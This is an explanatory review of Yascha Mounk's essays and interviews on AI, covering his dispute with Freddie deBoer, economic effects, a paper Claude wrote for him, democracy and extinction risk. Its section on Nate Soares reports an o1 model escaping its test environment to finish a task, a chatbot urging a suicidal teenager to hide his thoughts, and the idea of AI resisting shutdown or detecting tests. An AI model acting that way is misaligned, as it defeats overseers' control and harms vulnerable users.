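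deBoer answers that Mounk has changed the subject. The parrot phrase is a theory of how the models work, so in his view a list of their achievements cannot refute it. Language models do not reason, he writes, and have no mental space in which they could. He thinks this has practical consequences, because it is hard to hold a system accountable or interpret its answers if it only imitates reasoning. His evidence is that ChatGPT had recently lost badly at chess to a video game console from the 1970s. He adds that chatbots usually say they cannot reason when someone asks them.

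Mounk's argument from results works for the economic question. A company that wants its invoices sorted does not need to know whether the software understands them. The argument is weaker when people must decide whether to trust a model with an unfamiliar problem, since a system that only recalls similar cases may fail there without warning. But results can also test deBoer's theory, because if models can only recombine what people have written, they should fail at problems that nobody has solved.

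Both men overstate their case on chess. Mounk says today's chatbots "vastly outperform" Deep Blue. They could do far more than Deep Blue, but in 2025 ordinary chatbots played much worse chess and sometimes made illegal moves. deBoer's example shows that ChatGPT was bad at chess, but not that it couldn't reason, since plenty of people who can reason would lose to the same console.

A contributor to the *Culture War Roundup* asked whether deBoer would change his mind if someone showed him a strong language model built for chess. Researchers at Google DeepMind had already built something close. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained the type of network used in language models to choose chess moves without looking ahead, and it reached grandmaster strength in fast online games against people. The network learned from a conventional chess engine's ratings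 of positions, so its skill still came from calculation. But it supports Mounk's idea that something like trained intuition can replace much of the calculation during a game.

Mathematics is a harder test, because AI can try unsolved problems and a computer can check the result. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that it came with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. Many researchers had built results on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, so a system that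 only repeated the literature would have repeated that assumption.

A month later, both companies released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Whether VP equals VNP had been an open question since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that these proofs too came in a form that a computer can check.

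deBoer's flat statement that language models do not reason has not survived these results, at least if reasoning means working out a valid route to a conclusion that nobody had reached before. If he means conscious understanding, the proofs do not settle the matter. The parrot phrase also describes less of the technology than it did in 2021. Companies now train models further by rewarding them for correct solutions, so imitation of human text is no longer the only source of their abilities.

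### Economic impact

Mounk's last group of denialists thinks AI will matter little to the economy. He conceded that the promised productivity gains had not arrived and that most office work had changed little, though he thought computer programmers had already suffered. He responded first with the example of the dot-com bubble, which burst in 2000. Investors had overvalued many useless companies, but they were right about the internet, and 25 years later the technology-heavy NASDAQ index stood four times higher than before the crash.

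deBoer thinks Mounk is reading history backwards from a happy ending. Many of the companies never recovered, he writes, and the egalitarian internet that people once predicted never came about. He also cites the economist Ha-Joon Chang's view that the washing machine did more for the economy than the internet. The NASDAQ did not regain its peak of March 2000 until 2015, so even investors who were right about the technology could wait fifteen years to get their money back. The dot-com case therefore shows that a bubble is no proof that a technology is unimportant. It cannot show that AI is important.

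Mounk's better argument is that firms are slow to adopt a technology that comes from outside their industry and affects every industry, because they must first reorganise their work around it. They can easily adopt a small improvement that their own industry has developed. His example is medicine, where he says studies suggest that AI matches the most skilled doctors at tasks such as interpreting complex test results, but strict regulation and doctors' interest in keeping their jobs have kept medical practice almost unchanged.

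This argument has some historical support. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David showed that American factories gained little from electricity for decades. The large gains came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had redesigned their buildings and workflows around small electric motors. DeBoer also cites electrification as a real revolution. He asks believers in AI to show him changes as visible as those from electric light, from the fall in maternal deaths between 1800 and 2000, or from the car, which remade the United States within 25 years. ChatGPT was less than three years old when he wrote, and none of his examples would have passed this test that early.

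The weakness of Mounk's argument is that a believer can explain away any disappointing figure as a delay. He says it would be foolish to expect the "dam" that protects medicine to hold forever, but not how long it might hold or what evidence would change his mind. deBoer also points out that Mounk says little about who would receive the gains. Monopolies and inequality could keep them from most people even if productivity rose as Mounk expects.

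Mounk is least cautious about jobs. Economists often observe that earlier technologies destroyed some occupations and created others. Printing eliminated the work of scribes, for example, but there are now podcast publicists. Mounk replies that humanity has never faced a machine that outperforms most people at most tasks, and he expects capable robots to threaten manual work too. He calls it an open question whether new jobs will replace the old ones, but suspects that the economists will be wrong in the same way as Thomas Malthus. Malthus's theory that population growth keeps people poor described the past well until he published it in 1798, but industrial growth then proved it wrong.

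The comparison shows that a long-standing pattern can break, but it gives no reason to think this one will. Employment figures to late 2026 are still inconclusive. Malthus, a pessimist who underestimated how well people would adapt, is also an awkward example for Mounk.

### Forecasts and motives

deBoer has a more general reason for doubt, which is that confident forecasts of a new age have a bad record. His closest parallel is the Human Genome Project, which produced the first nearly complete sequence of human DNA in 2003. Leading scientists expected it to transform medicine, and futurists spoke of ending death, but he considers the consequences notoriously underwhelming. The example is a good reason to distrust experts' timetables. As a guide to AI it is weaker, because the project produced data that scientists then had to learn to use, while people were already using chatbots for everyday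 work when deBoer wrote.

He also gives a psychological explanation for the excitement about AI. People experience the world from the centre of their own lives, he argues, so they easily believe that they live at the most important moment in history. He adds that many are unhappy with modern life and want something to release them from it. He compares the excitement to religious and revolutionary movements that expected the world to start over, from the Jacobins to the Xhosa cattle-killing of the 1850s, which ended in famine. He thinks the safest bet is that tomorrow will be more or less like today.

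A contributor to the *Culture War Roundup* called this "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why people hold a mistaken belief before showing that it is mistaken. The contributor shared many of deBoer's doubts about language models and acknowledged that deBoer also argues from facts, but thought the psychology irrelevant to whether a forecast is true. Still, deBoer's point is a reason to give little weight to Mounk's conviction by itself that our age is special, since people in every age tend to think this of their own. But some of those people were right, including anyone in Manchester in 1820 who expected the factories to change everything. The assumption that the future will resemble the present is much less reliable over fifty years than from one day to the next.

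The diagnosis also fits Mounk poorly, because someone who hopes AI will free him from ordinary life would be unlikely to give so much space to mass unemployment and human extinction. deBoer also guessed that Mounk was defensive because language models did most of his writing, but later added a note accepting Mounk's denial.

Near the end of his essay, Mounk admits that although he is convinced AI is "underhyped", he finds it hard to act on that belief. He is not a programmer and does not move in technology circles, so he struggles to work out whom to talk to. Most articles in Persuasion did not touch on AI, and those that did often attracted surprisingly little attention. deBoer took this passage as a display of virtue, but it reads more like a confession that Mounk's own magazine shared the fault he had found in the rest of the press.

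## Essays and interviews on AI since late 2025

In his 2025 essay, Mounk credited AI with many abilities but cited no test for most of them. In February 2026 he tested one himself by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write a paper in political theory, the field of his doctorate. He describes the experiment in *The Humanities Are About to Be Automated*, an essay for Persuasion. He considered the test demanding because an original paper needs careful interpretation of old texts and a new idea about questions that people have argued over for thousands of years. He admitted that the field also suits a language model, since it requires no new data and the classic texts probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

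### A paper by Claude

Mounk asked Claude to help him write a paper that a top journal could publish. Claude looked up recent articles and proposed five ideas, and Mounk chose one he found promising. He then uploaded two recent papers from the journal *Political Theory* and asked for an outline that followed the field's conventions. Claude wrote the paper one section at a time, and Mounk gave a single round of general comments on each. For example, he thought too much of the section on John Stuart Mill covered the familiar case for free speech in *On Liberty*, so he asked for quotations from more obscure texts such as letters. The draft was ready less than two hours after he had the idea, and he spent more of that time reading than Claude spent writing.

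The paper is about the power of companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI. Political theorists who study corporations usually ask whether firms rule people as states do, for example when employers give orders to their staff. Claude's paper argues that the greater danger is "epistemic domination", a company's unaccountable power over the conditions in which citizens form their beliefs. Search engines, news feeds and chatbots influence which questions people ask and which answers they find plausible.

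The paper draws on Alexis de Tocqueville's fear that majority opinion in a democracy can narrow what people are able to think, and on Mill's view that a society needs competing ideas to keep its judgement sound. Free speech rights offer little protection when an algorithm selects a citizen's feed, because nobody has censored or silenced that citizen. The paper concludes that better voting or deliberation cannot secure self-government while a few companies control the information that citizens reason from.

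Mounk was confident that a serious journal would publish the paper after minor revisions. He decided against submitting it under false pretences because the ethics of such hoaxes are contested and university review boards tend to disapprove of them. He checked only a few references because he wanted readers to see the original output, and he expected some mistakes. The first footnote has a gap where a citation should be, and the last refers to a companion article "currently in preparation", though Mounk mentions no such article. One reader could not find two of the cited works, but for one of them relied on a journal website whose latest issue was from 2021, which is poor evidence that a 2022 article does not exist.

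An editor could correct these faults quickly, but a referee would probably care more about originality. The footnotes list several earlier works on epistemic domination, so the paper's contribution depends on applying the idea to AI companies using Tocqueville and Mill. Mounk called the paper "not exactly earth-shatteringly original", but said he would have respected a fellow doctoral student who had written it.

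Readers objected that his own expertise had steered the work. He knew which of the five ideas was worth pursuing, which journal to imitate and which passages of Mill every political theorist has read. His contribution, which he called "very minimal", took little time, but someone without his training might have picked a worse topic and missed the problem with the Mill section. He also judged the paper himself, knowing who had written it. He predicted that motivated reasoning would lead critics to dismiss it, but he had argued for a year that sceptics underrated AI, so motivated reasoning could just as easily have led him to overrate it.

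One real success is enough to refute the claim that AI is incapable of such work. Mounk's case shows that a model, with light direction from a trained theorist, can write a draft that he considers nearly publishable. It doesn't show how often this would happen or what referees would think. To find that out, a journal could send referees a mix of human and AI papers without telling them which was which, and someone who had never studied political theory could repeat Mounk's steps.

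In August 2026 Philosophy & Public Affairs, a leading journal in political philosophy, published an article written largely by Claude. The philosopher Simon Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. The article supports Mounk's claim that AI can write publishable work in the field. But Goldstein contributed more than Mounk had, which also supports the readers who thought expertise still mattered. Later that month the journal decided to ban AI-authored content, as Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports.

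There is a case for such bans even if the AI papers are good. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) argues that expert human authorship is itself evidence that an idea deserves attention, and would be even if a language model had produced exactly the same words. Nobody can read everything, so scholars rely on the reputations of authors and journals to decide what to read. The argument would be weaker if AI papers became reliably good, but until then large numbers of them would make that choice harder.

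### What Mounk wants from universities

Mounk also complained that professors at top universities put more effort into niche articles for a handful of colleagues than into teaching and mentoring, largely because their careers depend on publishing. He had always thought this absurd, and considers it "totally indefensible" once AI can write the articles. He expects the humanities to matter more, because people will need help to find a place in a world that needs them less. He called for a radical change in how these fields pursue and teach knowledge, but did not specify what change.

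One common reply was that scholarship exists to produce people who understand things, and that papers are only a means to that end. Mounk would probably agree, since this is close to his own complaint about professors. But the reply is a problem for his title, because if the humanities exist to educate people, a machine that writes papers has not automated them.

In *Kelly Born on All the Ways AI Is Changing Politics*, a December 2025 interview, Mounk said that thinking often requires writing, because people discover gaps in their reasoning when they try to put it on paper. He feared that many students would now finish school and university without ever writing an essay. At Johns Hopkins he planned to set a pen-and-paper exam for the first time, while letting students use AI as much as they liked for the final paper. His experiment with Claude also suggests a reason to keep asking people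 to write. He could direct the work in a few sentences because he had spent most of a decade learning to write the kind of paper he asked for.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser replied to the essay a day later in *When Mind and Phil Review are publishing papers by Claude 7.3*. He accepted the experiment as "a kind of existence proof" and discussed how it would affect academic prestige. Leading philosophy journals accept very few papers, and universities treat publication in them as a signal in hiring and promotion. Schliesser has long argued that this slows the growth of knowledge and gives a few gatekeepers too much power. He would therefore be glad if AI separated the spread of knowledge from the competition for jobs, although he would miss the recognition of his peers.

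But he doubted that teaching and mentoring could replace publication as a source of prestige. Prestige requires scarcity and a way to distinguish finely between people, and he thought teaching offers little of either. He also worried that top universities might find they could do without the prestige of the humanities and close those departments. The first objection is a serious difficulty for Mounk, because universities that stop counting articles will still have to choose between many applicants for each post, and Mounk has not proposed another way to do it.

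### Democratic politics

Mounk recorded several long interviews on AI in the autumn of 2025, starting with the computer scientists David Bau and Geoffrey Hinton on how the technology works. Kelly Born, who runs the Packard Foundation's democracy programme, was his guest on 16 December. Mounk told her he feared "an age of cynicism". He worried less that people would believe fake videos than that they would stop trusting real ones, which would leave a democracy without the shared facts it needs. Born shared his priorities and thought voters were now too polarised for AI propaganda to change many votes.

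Mounk also feared that chatbots would tell people what they wanted to hear about politics. He noted that the evidence for echo chambers on social media was mixed. But companies train chatbots to please their users, so a progressive and a conservative might each be told that the other side is obviously wrong. He saw no good remedy. If companies gave everyone the same answers, somebody in Silicon Valley would decide which political values to present as true, and he considered that just as problematic.

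He was more relaxed about AI in public administration. Mounk answered the common objection that an algorithm might discriminate by arguing that officials discriminate too, so the question is whether AI would reduce bias. He compared this with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have a much better safety record than human drivers but cause outrage when one runs over a cat. The comparison with the status quo is sensible, but averages don't show that faulty software can repeat the same error in every case, while a biased official affects only his own cases. Born gave the example of MIDAS, a system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to screen unemployment claims. Its many mistakes drove some claimants into bankruptcy.

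Mounk's most far-reaching concern was an "AI resource curse", an idea he took from research on oil states. Rulers who need taxes from an educated middle class have a reason to invest in schools, and the taxpayers can demand a say in return. A king who lives on oil revenue can ignore them. If AI replaces much of the middle class, Mounk argued, the people at the top will depend less on ordinary citizens for taxes, and drones and robots might eventually reduce their need for loyal soldiers too.

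Mounk had argued in *The People vs. Democracy* that rising living standards helped to keep citizens loyal to the system, and he now extended that argument by asking what keeps the powerful loyal to it. The analogy with oil is imperfect, because oil money usually goes straight to the government, while AI profits go first to companies that a government would have to tax. Norway was also already a democracy when it found oil and remained one, which suggests that much would depend on how strong a country's institutions were when the money arrived. Mounk's earlier work gives him reasons to worry about the strength of those institutions.

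### Extinction and the race to build AI

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* (25 November 2025), he told Mounk that engineers "grow" modern AI by adjusting trillions of numbers and do not understand the result. He said that a model trained to solve hard problems also learns to persist and get around obstacles, and may come to treat people who want to switch it off as obstacles too.

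Soares argued that such a system would also want the wrong things. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they ended up with a taste for ice cream and invented birth control. He expects AI to similarly develop goals only loosely related to its training. An AI far more intelligent than people would then pursue those goals at humanity's expense, and he thinks people would lose the fight.

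Mounk questioned several steps in Soares's argument. Soares described a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to steal a file from a server the testers had forgotten to switch on. The model got out of its test environment, started the server and took the file. Mounk pointed out that it was still doing what the testers had asked, though in a way they had not expected. That is worrying, but it looks more like the old problem of giving a computer precise instructions than a machine with desires of its own.

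Mounk gave a similar explanation for a case in which a chatbot encouraged a suicidal teenager to hide his thoughts from his parents. The company had trained the chatbot to please users and to obey safety rules, and Mounk thought these aims had conflicted. Soares replied that the chatbot gave this advice even though it would say, if asked, that such advice was wrong. He thought it had drives its makers never intended, but he was not accusing it of malice.

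Mounk's and Soares's accounts are closer than they sounded in the exchange. By Mounk's own explanation, the company wanted a helpful chatbot, rewarded it for users' approval, and got one that flattered people in danger. That is a mild version of what Soares predicts. They disagree mainly about whether such failures will stay small enough to correct. Mounk observed that humans have drifted from evolution's "goal" and are still thriving. He added that nobody supervised human evolution, whereas engineers can watch AI develop and intervene, at least if it improves slowly.

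The human example is less reassuring than Mounk suggested, because in Soares's comparison AI is in the position of humans, who are thriving, and people are in the position of evolution, whose "goal" humans now largely ignore. Mounk's point about supervision is stronger. Soares agreed that humanity could still shut AI down, but said this would become harder as powerful chips spread and as models learned to recognise when someone was testing them. Mounk found it "really compelling" that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover ways to act in the physical world.

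In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, from 4 April 2026, Mounk said Soares had seemed too pessimistic about the danger and too optimistic that governments would stop anyone from building superintelligence. He thought shutting AI down was neither feasible nor desirable, given what it could do for medicine and science. But he called the fear of disaster "not exactly far-fetched", without putting a number on the risk. He also raised deBoer's objection that people like to believe they live at the decisive moment in history, and answered that no earlier generation had built tools this powerful.

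Mallaby, who has written a book about Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, discussed why people who fear AI compete to build it. He said that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all began with a concern for safety, and that OpenAI and Anthropic each set out to be safer than an existing rival. He attributed their behaviour to human nature, saying that people have always accepted risks for the sake of new technology. Mounk recalled Hinton's remark that the thrill of discovery is hard to resist, and noted that Anthropic, founded by people worried about OpenAI, was now in some ways in the lead.

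Mallaby made most of the proposals on regulation. He would stop companies from releasing their most powerful models for anyone to download, make them spend more on safety research, and have a public agency test models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. Mounk did not endorse these proposals. He pointed out that downloadable models have benefits, such as letting people process confidential documents on their own computers. He doubted that anyone yet knew which rules would control the gravest risks without losing most of the benefits.

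He also thought some people in the European Union were naive to expect its AI rules to become a world standard, as its car rules have, because Europe has few important AI companies. That reason is weak, since the EU's influence comes from the size of its market, and foreign carmakers follow its rules to sell there. Mounk also argued, more convincingly, that European law will not stop a biological weapon at the border if someone uses a downloadable model to design one. Later, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, he discussed American policy with Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Their discussion included Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over how the government could use the company's models.

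### Jobs

Mounk has become more cautious about predicting AI's effect on jobs since his 2025 essay, in which he suspected that economists were wrong to expect enough new work. He told Born in December 2025 that the outcome was "really unclear". He gave radiologists as an encouraging example. Software had taken over some of their tasks, but demand for scans had grown and they now spent more time on difficult work. But he repeated his earlier worry that a machine able to match people at every intellectual task might leave displaced workers nowhere to go. He was not convinced by any of the remedies he and Born discussed, such as a universal basic income, because they were hard to pay for or organise and would not replace the meaning that people find in work.

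In the conversation with Mallaby, Mounk called it "very naive" to think that every job would disappear within three years, because regulation and the variety of tasks in a job would prevent it. But he argued that much smaller losses could destabilise a country. If many well-paid professionals lost their jobs, they would compete for the remaining jobs and push down wages in those too. He compared this with the Industrial Revolution, when by his account ordinary people's living standards did not rise for about 50 years. Mallaby agreed, and thought that losses of 20 percent in an occupation would be enough to cause mass unhappiness.

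This is a better argument than the one from 2025, since it no longer requires AI to outperform people at most tasks. Mounk also put the question to three economists in 2026. *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*, from 28 March, is the most relevant to Mounk's doubts about basic income, because it deals with the dignity that workers lose with their jobs and that a cheque cannot restore. Autor is known for showing that American towns which lost factories to Chinese competition suffered for many years, although the job losses were small compared with the national workforce. *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, from 25 April, covers whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive. In August, Daron Acemoglu discussed how to shape AI in a conversation about liberalism and shared prosperity.

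A fall in white-collar employment would not by itself prove Mounk right about AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during a sharp rise in interest rates and soon after a hiring boom at technology companies, either of which could have reduced hiring in the following years. To isolate AI's effect, economists would need to compare hiring in occupations where AI can do much of the work with hiring in similar occupations where it cannot.

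Mounk was thinking of established professionals who lose their jobs, but companies could instead keep their staff and hire fewer new people. That would hurt graduates first, and it could continue for years without the sudden layoffs that force governments to act. Mounk's argument also implies that wages will fall for the professionals who keep their jobs, which employment figures alone cannot test.
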